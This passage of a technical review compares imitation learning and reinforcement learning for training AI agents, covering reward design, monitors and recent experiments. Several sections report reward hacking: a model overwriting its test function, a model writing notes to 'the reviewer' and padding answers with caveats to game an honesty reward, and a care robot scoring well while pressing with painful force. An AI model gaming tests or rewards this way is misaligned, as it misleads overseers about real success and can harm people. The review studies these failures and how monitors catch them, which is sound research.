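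The shortest-path potential worked best, and it required a map of the lava. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, but a designer who already knew those values would hardly need to train the agent. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) instead gets the potential from a model that estimates progress from images. Wrong estimates can slow the training but can't change the best policy, even if the estimates shift during training. But according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful work on robots has used simpler shaping without this guarantee.

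### Reading the reward as evidence

A designer cannot list every situation in advance. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose that the agent should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

where V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β here stands for how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

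In their example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets about lava. The robot would have behaved the same in those tests whether the true reward for lava was 0 or −100, so the written reward is not evidence for one value over the other. Suppose the robot later meets lava, and crossing it would save six steps worth 1 point each. A robot that takes the written reward literally gains 6 by crossing. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward scores crossing at −94 and going round at 0, so it goes round. In simulation, this method reliably avoided lava when the robot could identify each kind of terrain. It did less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava.

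The robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect it will have to ask the designer follow-up questions, which takes the designer's time. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tries to make each question more useful by choosing the situations most likely to expose a mistake. One such situation, a road with only two other cars, looked easy but led the simulated vehicle to crash.

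The food-and-water study partly supports the assumption behind inverse reward design. Most participants' rewards (83%) worked when the food and water were close together, and many of these failed when the food and water were far apart. But the other 17% failed even with the two close together. Participants also tended to make the same mistake, whereas the formula treats errors as random.

### Letting a language model write the reward

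Language models can now run the whole trial-and-error cycle of reward design. A model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions. The software trains a policy on each, keeps the best and returns the results to the model for another round. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round for a robot arm that has to press a button. The policies trained on its eight rewards had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

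The researchers, from the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, compared six published systems on the same tasks and tested 30 design choices. Only four choices clearly helped, all of them simple, such as summarising the feedback and keeping the best version of a policy from any point in its training. The researchers then combined a few simple choices to build two systems that outranked all six. One of the two had no access to the official score and relied on a vision model's judgement of the results. A full search took 40 training runs, so the method uses computing power in place of a designer's time.

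A high score did not always mean that the robot had done what people wanted. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each had completed its task. Their ratings agreed well with the official scores for robot arms (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for humanoid robots (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned over 75% of the available reward, but the raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching an itch, even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Until people noticed, the vision model also scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. This was a small study by the systems' own developers, but they had little reason to exaggerate these failures.

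Rewards written by a model also lack the guarantee that potential-based shaping gives. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus at every step can give an agent a reason to put off finishing the task. Automation therefore saves people much of the work of writing a reward, but they still have to check it. They can do this by comparing the reward's ranking of behaviours with their own, though *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cautions that this comparison can mislead if people misreport their preferences.

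Developers can also use a monitor to catch cheating during training. *Steering RL Training* tests this with a small model that learned to pass programming problems by overwriting the function that tested its code. Without a monitor, the model cheated on 79% of test problems. When a monitor caught every case and the trainers penalised the cheating, the rate fell to about zero without harming the model's programming. When the researchers made 10% of the monitor's verdicts wrong, the model still learned to cheat in one of three training runs. Less accurate monitors also tended to harm the model's programming.

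The perfect monitor had the results of the full set of tests, so it already had the correct grader. A classifier that read the model's internal activations eliminated cheating even though it was only 80% accurate, but the researchers had trained it on labelled examples of this exploit. Both monitors required someone to find the exploit first.

### When environments outnumber reviewers

Anthropic's statement of August 2026 describes the same problem of trial and error in a very large training run. In February, the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after the model started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. The model had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers and caveats. The designers changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier checkpoint.

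By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than people could vet them or fix their flaws. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In April the company stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. It introduced a common specification for rewards, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again. During the freeze it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

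Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, and a monitor flags 90% of the flawed ones and 10% of the sound ones. Half of its 180 warnings would then be wrong, and reviewers who notice this may begin to doubt the correct ones too.

After the security incidents that summer, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and kept some closed until people could review them by hand. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. A flawed reward can thus delay training by weeks, in addition to the hours spent on repairs.

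### What imitation needs instead

Imitation needs no grader, but it takes experts' time. InstructGPT's 10,000 demonstrations would have taken 2,500 hours to write if each took 15 minutes. Stronger models can write demonstrations far more cheaply, and they wrote most of the million used for Tülu 3.

Demonstrations usually need less checking than rewards. If 1% of demonstrations contain a trick, a policy cloned from them will use it about 1% of the time, so a few bad recordings among thousands may do little harm. Reinforcement learning can amplify any trick that scores well, so a single flaw in the grader can ruin the whole task.

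Methods such as counterfactual teaching take more of the expert's time because the expert has to answer questions about the learner's own attempts. If an expert labels every step of 1,000 attempts with 20 steps each, and each label takes 30 seconds, the labelling takes 167 hours. Labelling only the steps where the imitator is uncertain could reduce this. Unlike recordings, the answers also go out of date, because the next model will make different mistakes and reach different situations.

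Recording what the expert knew takes little work if the company plans for it. For example, a support desk can attach the server log to every ticket automatically. If the company has already deleted the logs, it can't add them to old threads and has to collect new demonstrations.

A causal diagram takes little effort to draw and may work for many tasks, as long as the same things influence the experts in all of them. Most of the effort goes into finding out what belongs in the diagram, which may mean sitting with the engineers as they work. Recordings won't reveal an omission, so a team can't be sure the diagram is complete.

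### A worked comparison

Suppose a company wants an assistant that can deal with several kinds of server fault. The figures below are assumptions, in hours of expert time, and not industry prices:

| Work | Hours | How often |
|---|---|---|
| **Imitation** | | |
| Software to record what engineers see | 200 | Once |
| Causal diagram | 40 | Once |
| 200 demonstrations of 15 minutes each | 50 | Per kind of fault |
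| Checking the recordings | 5 | Per kind of fault |
| Answering 100 questions of 6 minutes each | 10 | Per kind of fault, for each new model |
| **Reinforcement learning** | | |
| Test servers and monitoring | 600 | Once |
| Simulating the fault and writing the grader | 30 | Per kind of fault |
| Watching the training and revising the reward | 15 | Per kind of fault, for each new model |
| Searching for exploits | 5 | Per kind of fault, for each new model |

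For the first model and n kinds of fault, imitation takes 240 + 65n hours and reinforcement learning takes 600 + 50n. Imitation therefore takes fewer hours than reinforcement learning below 24 kinds of fault and more above that. At 100 kinds, imitation takes 6,740 hours and reinforcement learning takes 5,600.

Each new model then adds 10 hours per kind of fault for imitation and 20 for reinforcement learning, because a reward tuned for one learner may not suit the next and a more capable model may find new exploits. At 100 kinds of fault, the totals are almost equal by the second model, at 7,740 hours for imitation and 7,600 for reinforcement learning. By the third, imitation has taken less time, at 8,740 hours against 9,600. The comparison leaves out computing power, which would count mainly against reinforcement learning, and any difference in how well the two assistants work.

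The result depends heavily on two of the assumptions. If the company already has tests that can serve as a grader, and adapting them takes 5 hours per kind of fault instead of 30, reinforcement learning takes fewer hours for the first model when there are more than nine kinds of fault. If searching for exploits takes 20 hours instead of 5, each further kind of fault takes 65 hours with either method, and reinforcement learning never makes up for the extra hours it needs at the start.

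## Experiments that compare or combine imitation and reinforcement learning

Since early 2025, several groups have trained the same model on the same tasks using both imitation and reinforcement learning. Their imitation method is nearly always plain behaviour cloning, which does not correct for the learner's own actions or for knowledge that only the expert has.

### Changing the rules after training

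*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on two tasks. Both methods started from the same lightly fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 Vision 11B and used the same amount of computing power. In the first task, the model was given four playing cards and had to write a formula that used each card once and equalled 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the second task, the model had to follow directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right" in the test.

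| Accuracy under the new rule | Before | After cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, shown as an image | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The street figures count single steps, and the card figures count whole problems. Reinforcement learning also did better when only the images changed. In a test of only 18 routes across nine cities, the model trained on New York streets completed 14 routes (77.8%) with reinforcement learning and 2 (11.1%) with cloning.

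The two groups of models differed in their training data as well as their loss function. With reinforcement learning, the model could try each card problem up to five times, and after each attempt it received a checker's message describing what had gone wrong. The cloned model was trained only on correct first answers. When Chu and colleagues allowed a single attempt, reinforcement learning's gain on the text version of the card game was only 0.5 percentage points, compared with 6.0 points for ten attempts. They also tried cloning from recordings that included errors and the checker's messages, and the model still got worse under the new rule. The extra attempts therefore explain much of reinforcement learning's gain, but not why cloning made the model worse.

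Reinforcement learning also needed some imitation first. Without it, the base model's output was so rambling that the checker could not find an answer to grade, and no run improved. After too much imitation, the model was overfitted to the old rule, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute the damage to the demonstrations. They repeated the card experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. At first they saw the same collapse. They then built a Sokoban test whose prompt told the model to answer with numbers, but whose grader accepted only the original words "up", "down", "left" and "right". The cloned models scored about as well on this test as on the original puzzle. They had learned to solve the puzzle, but they ignored the instruction about how to answer, which had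 been the same in every training example.

The Sokoban model ignored an input it needed because that input had never varied in training. This is nearly the opposite of the brake-light problem, in which the driving model relied on an input that had not influenced the expert. To fix the Sokoban model, Lin and colleagues replaced the names of the four moves with random words in each training example and explained in the prompt what the words meant. The cloned models then followed unfamiliar instructions, and their success on the fake test collapsed, as it should have.

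Larger grids and extra boxes remained difficult until the demonstrations also included reasoning. With both changes, cloning matched or beat reinforcement learning on these tasks. But the demonstrations with reasoning came from a model that the researchers had trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct answers. Cloning can evidently pass on what a model learned through reinforcement learning, but the experiment does not show whether cloning would have done as well without that earlier training.

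The length of training can also affect how well cloning appears to generalise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that cloning long chains of reasoning first lowers a model's performance in other subjects and later raises it above the starting level, so a short experiment would record only the loss. It also reports that low-quality demonstrations hurt performance and that weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning rather than the method. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts that reinforcement learning generalises better in models that work with images, and tries to close the gap by filtering the demonstrations. The claim that cloning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises therefore seems too broad. It fits cloning from uniform demonstrations, which is what Chu and colleagues tested.

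### How much a model forgets

Training on a new task can damage old skills. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) used reinforcement learning and cloning to train a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They then tested skills unrelated to the training. Reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. To make the comparison fair, they trained dozens of versions with different settings and looked at the best trade-offs between new and old skills that each method reached. Both methods improved the new skill, but the old ones hardly changed with reinforcement learning and got worse with cloning, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

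The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this most closely in a small network trained to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, where any even answer counted as correct for an even digit. The divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot of an earlier task, recognising clothes. In the language models, it explained 71%.

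Suppose the original network, shown a 4, answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 19%, "0" 1% and an odd digit 20%. Reinforcement learning can reach full accuracy by dropping the odd answers and scaling up the rest, to 75%, 24% and 1%. The trained network's divergence from the original is −ln 0.8, or 0.22. If the demonstrations always label a 4 as "0", cloning also reaches full accuracy, but the divergence is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to the fully successful policy with the smallest such divergence from the original. The best predictor of forgetting was the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original network to the trained one, but in the digit experiment both directions predicted it well.

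Reinforcement learning's advantage in reducing forgetting therefore comes from the answers the model learns from. A network that cloned the labels that kept the divergence as small as possible forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Cloning the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also worked as well as reinforcement learning.

They also compared four training methods on the chemistry task. Two used the model's own answers and two used answers from elsewhere, and one method in each pair also penalised wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused little forgetting, even the one without the penalty, which only cloned the model's correct answers. This counts against the explanation of Lai and colleagues, who reported the same advantage for reinforcement learning in 2025 but attributed it to learning from mistakes. The experiments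 used models with at most 7 billion parameters, and nobody yet knows why a larger divergence on a new task should damage unrelated skills.

### Why a learned reward helps

Developers can train a policy directly on people's comparisons between pairs of answers, or they can train a reward model on those comparisons and then use reinforcement learning. The reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, so training one first should not help. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods lead to the same policy if the optimisation is exact and the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions.

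Their experimental results did not match the theorem. They trained models to summarise text by two routes, using the same human comparisons, starting model and optimiser for both. In the direct route, the policy learned from the comparisons themselves. In the other, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model trained on the comparisons ranked them, and the policy learned to prefer the best to the worst. GPT-4o judged the second route's summaries to be better. The second route also improved policies that had already been trained directly, without any new human data.

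Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gain. Nearly tripling the number of texts barely helped, so the gain did not seem to come from having more examples. It also persisted when all the comparisons came from a single policy's summaries. They were most convinced by the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. Similarly, a model can judge a route through a maze by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy needs the right direction at every point. If the learned reward is simple, training only has to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. Their results supported this explanation, as a reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better.

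Both routes in this experiment learned from human comparisons, so it does not compare reinforcement learning with cloning, though the researchers think similar arguments apply to cloning. The puzzle about information does not arise with an automatic checker, because running a program's tests can reveal a fault that no demonstration showed.

### Small agents and their teachers

*ZeroHero* (Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues, 2026) trained agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from scratch on three tasks. Each agent first cloned a much larger language model's successful attempts at the task, then trained further with reinforcement learning. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent can earn up to 22 achievements. In WebShop, it has to find and buy a product that fits a request. In a version of the ALFWorld household tasks, the request omits a detail, such as where an object should go, and the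 agent has to ask for it.

| Task | Expert | Reinforcement learning after imitation | The same, with continued expert supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, achievements in training | 12 | 14.3 | 15.4 |
| WebShop, success in training | 70% | 50.0% | 67.2% |
| Household, 60 validation tasks | not reported | 93.3% | 83.3% |
| Household, 134 test tasks | 67.9% | 74.4% | not reported |

The last row is the most reliable comparison with the expert. The Crafter and WebShop figures describe performance during training, and the researchers used the validation tasks, where the agent started from about 50%, to follow its progress. On new household tasks, the agent still outperforms the expert, but by 6.5 percentage points, much less than one would expect from the 93.3% figure.

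Imitation alone also came close to the expert. An agent with 10 million parameters reached 67.2% on the household test after cloning about 63,000 recorded decisions. The agent that reached 74.4% had 5 million parameters and cloned about half as many decisions before reinforcement learning. More demonstrations or a larger model did not always help. With the full set of recordings, the 50-million-parameter agent completed only 41.0% of the household tasks.

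In WebShop, the agent came close to matching its expert only when the researchers kept training it on the expert's language between rounds of reinforcement learning. In the household tasks, the same supervision lowered success by ten points. Its effect on the quality of the agents' questions and explanations has not been measured.

Like the student, the household expert could not see the missing part of the request. A separate language model was given that part and answered the expert's questions, so the recordings contained examples of asking. Limiting the expert to what the student can see is a practical way to keep the expert's actions from depending on information the student lacks.

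In another experiment, the student did have less information than its expert: a 12.6-million-parameter agent played Crafter from images, while the expert also received a text description of the scene and its recent history. The student averaged 8.96 achievements after imitation, 18.48 after 50 million decisions of reinforcement learning with continued supervision, and 19.19 after a billion. Published scores for agents playing through text were 16.90 for GPT-6 Astra and 15.00 for Claude Opus 5. The researchers did not train a clone from an expert limited to the student's view, so they could not tell how much of the low score after imitation came from the missing information.

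### Rewarding the expert's choice

The method in *Agentic Critical Training* turns recordings into a reward. For each step in an expert's recording, the untrained model proposes an alternative action. The software then shows the model both actions in random order. The model reasons about them and gets a reward of 1 if it picks the expert's. After this comparison training, the model clones the expert as usual and may go on to reinforcement learning on the task itself. The results for Qwen3-8B were:

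| Training | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, unfamiliar settings | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 85.7 | 79.9 | 28.0 | 21.9 |
| Comparisons, then cloning | 89.8 | 83.6 | 32.0 | 32.9 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 94.3 | 90.8 | 39.5 | 30.5 |
| All three | 96.2 | 91.5 | 42.8 | 34.6 |

The figures for ScienceWorld, a set of simulated school experiments, are average scores out of 100. All other figures are success percentages. In ScienceWorld, comparisons followed by cloning scored slightly higher than cloning followed by reinforcement learning.

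Extra training does not explain the gain. Doubling the amount of cloning left the ScienceWorld score at 22.0, and doubling the amount of reinforcement learning lowered the score from 30.5 to 20.1. The comparisons may not need reinforcement learning, however. With the same pairs of actions, but with the model trained directly to prefer the expert's, the full training sequence scored 33.6 in ScienceWorld and 41.4 in WebShop. Most of the benefit there may come from seeing a plausible wrong action next to the right one.

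The method's main weakness is that it assumes the expert's action is better than the model's. Suppose an engineer restarts a server without reading the log, and the model proposes reading the log first. Comparison training reinforces the engineer's mistake, because it gives the model a reward of 1 for choosing the restart and, if reading the log is a permitted action, only 0.1 for choosing that.

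Early experience, the method Zhang, Chen and colleagues used to train a model to predict the results of alternative actions, also has a version that uses explanations. This version runs both the expert's action and an alternative, has a model use the results to explain why the expert's action was better, and trains the agent to reproduce the explanation and the expert's action. It needs no reward, but it assumes that the expert's action is better.

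*Agentic Critical Training* reports mixed results for the version with explanations. With Qwen3-8B, that version scored 22.8 in ScienceWorld, only 0.9 points above cloning. With Olmo 3, it succeeded on 42.6% of the familiar ALFWorld tasks, while cloning succeeded on 62.6%. The paper promotes a competing method, so its tests are weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be.

### Practising single turns from a recording

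*PivotRL* (2026), a paper from NVIDIA, also starts from recordings but does not require the expert's exact action. The software stops a recording at one turn and has the model write several possible next actions. A checker marks each one as acceptable or not, and reinforcement learning makes the acceptable ones more likely. The agent never has to finish the task during training. Before training, the software keeps only the turns where some attempts pass and others fail, with a preference for difficult ones. At 71% of randomly chosen turns, all the attempts got the same mark, so those turns would have provided no training signal.

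The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model separately for four kinds of task, using the same recordings for cloning and for PivotRL:

| Test | Before | Cloning | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that require tools (τ²-Bench) | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Verified) | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Work in a command terminal (Terminal-Bench) | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
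| Web research (BrowseComp) | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

Cloning did better than PivotRL on software repair. The reward's definition also affected results on τ²-Bench. Rewarding only exact matches to the expert's action gave a score of 57.3%, slightly less than cloning. A checker that accepted equivalent actions raised this to 59.7%, and selecting which turns to train on raised it to 63.8%.

The two methods differed most in how much the model forgot. On eight unrelated tests, cloning lowered scores by an average of 9.8 points, while PivotRL raised them by 0.2. Much of the loss came from cloning the terminal recordings, which lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86.0% to 21.6%. The average loss was about 4 points after training on conversations and 5.5 after software repair. This agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues, since PivotRL trains on actions the model already produces.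 The cloned model also had to adopt the expert's wording, even where its own would have worked.

On software repair, PivotRL performed as well as reinforcement learning on whole tasks, using about a quarter as many turns and less than a fifth of the time. NVIDIA has since used it to train Nemotron 3 Super, whose score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3% during the stage that included PivotRL. That stage also included other reinforcement learning, so PivotRL's share of the gain is unknown.

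In PivotRL and in the comparisons in *Agentic Critical Training*, the expert produces everything before the chosen turn, so the model practises continuing from an expert's diagnosis rather than from its own guess. Single-turn practice takes less compute partly because it leaves out the situations in which self-delusion occurs.

### Rewards in the prompt

Some agents keep a record of past attempts and their scores in the prompt instead of changing their parameters. If the model learned from the scores, it would repeat its good attempts and avoid its bad ones. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* by giving Qwen 3.5 9B its own earlier attempts at programming problems and ScienceWorld tasks, with true scores, reversed scores, random scores or no scores.

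Showing the model past attempts improved performance over starting afresh each time, but the scores attached to them hardly mattered. The model improved almost as much when the scores were reversed, so that the worst attempts were labelled as the best. In a further test, Kwon and colleagues gave six models the same five attempts with true, random or reversed scores. The attempts helped in 147 of 360 combinations of model and problem, but the true scores beat both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of those 147. Ties were counted as evidence that the scores don't matter, so the result may understate their effect when a problem is easy under any labels.

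The researchers also counted how often Qwen 3.5 9B wrote a program that matched one of ten stored attempts. Without any history in the prompt, 16.3% of its programs did, compared with 34.3% when the prompt included the attempts without scores. The share that matched the worst of the ten rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and was still 2.5% when the prompt included that program's true low score. Labelling every attempt as a failure or telling the model to try something different reduced copying only slightly. Moving the best program to the end of the list had a much larger effect, raising the share of programs that matched it from 3.0% to 13.2%.

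The model treated its own past attempts rather like demonstrations and copied them. Self-delusion or a general tendency to repeat text in the prompt could explain this. Replacing the attempts with written summaries stopped the copying, so for agents that keep a memory, storing a note about what failed may be safer than storing the failed attempt. The tests did not cover models with over 100 billion parameters or models trained specifically to use rewards in their prompts.

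### Whose mistakes the agent learns

An agent trained by imitation copies both the skills and the mistakes of its expert. Researchers often reduce this problem by discarding unsuccessful recordings, as Sorokin and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and *Agentic Critical Training* all did. The imitation in these experiments therefore already depends on a grader, which decides what counts as success.

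Discarding failed recordings can also introduce an error. Suppose an expert who does not know where the prize is opens one of the two boxes at random. Half the recordings end with a frog, and a clone trained on all of them would correctly predict a 50% chance of finding the prize. If the researchers keep only the successes, the prize is always in the opened box, as if the expert had known where it was. A clone trained on these will predict with certainty that the prize is in whichever box it picks. The danger is smaller in household tasks, where a successful recording can show the expert opening several empty cupboards before the right one.

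An agent trained with reinforcement learning does not have to copy the expert's habits, but it can develop faults that the grader does not detect, of which reward hacking is the extreme case. The Crafter agent's reward depended only on what it did, not on how it wrote. After plain reinforcement learning, 72% of its responses repeated the marker that introduces an action, up from none before. With continued expert supervision, the figure was 3%, although that agent had trained for only about half as many steps. Combining the methods can therefore correct faults that one of them would miss. It can also combine their faults, as when an agent rewarded for agreeing with the expert is rewarded for repeating the expert's mistake.

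### The comparison with causal imitation

None of these experiments includes an imitator that treats its own actions as interventions or corrects for what the expert knew, so they cannot show that reinforcement learning is better than causal imitation. Adding such an imitator to the card game and Sokoban experiments would not change this, because the model's input includes everything that determines the right answer and causal imitation would have nothing to correct. The maze experiments of Tagor and colleagues do compare causal imitators with ordinary ones, but not with an agent trained on a reward that people designed for the maze.

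The experiments also do not separate the effect of feedback on the model's own actions from the effect of the reward. A direct test could use the support assistant, which has to work without the server log that the engineers in the recordings have read. One copy of the assistant would clone the recordings, another would learn by counterfactual teaching from an engineer who can see the log, and a third would learn from a reward for repairing the server. A fourth would clone the same recordings but also receive the log, to show how much the missing information lowers the success rate. All four should also state how likely they think each repair is to work. If counterfactual teaching made those estimates accurate and brought the success rate close to that of reinforcement learning, most of the advantage over cloning would come from feedback on the assistant's own actions. If the estimates became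 accurate but many more repairs still failed than with reinforcement learning, the assistant would be learning something else from the reward, such as to ask the customer for the log.
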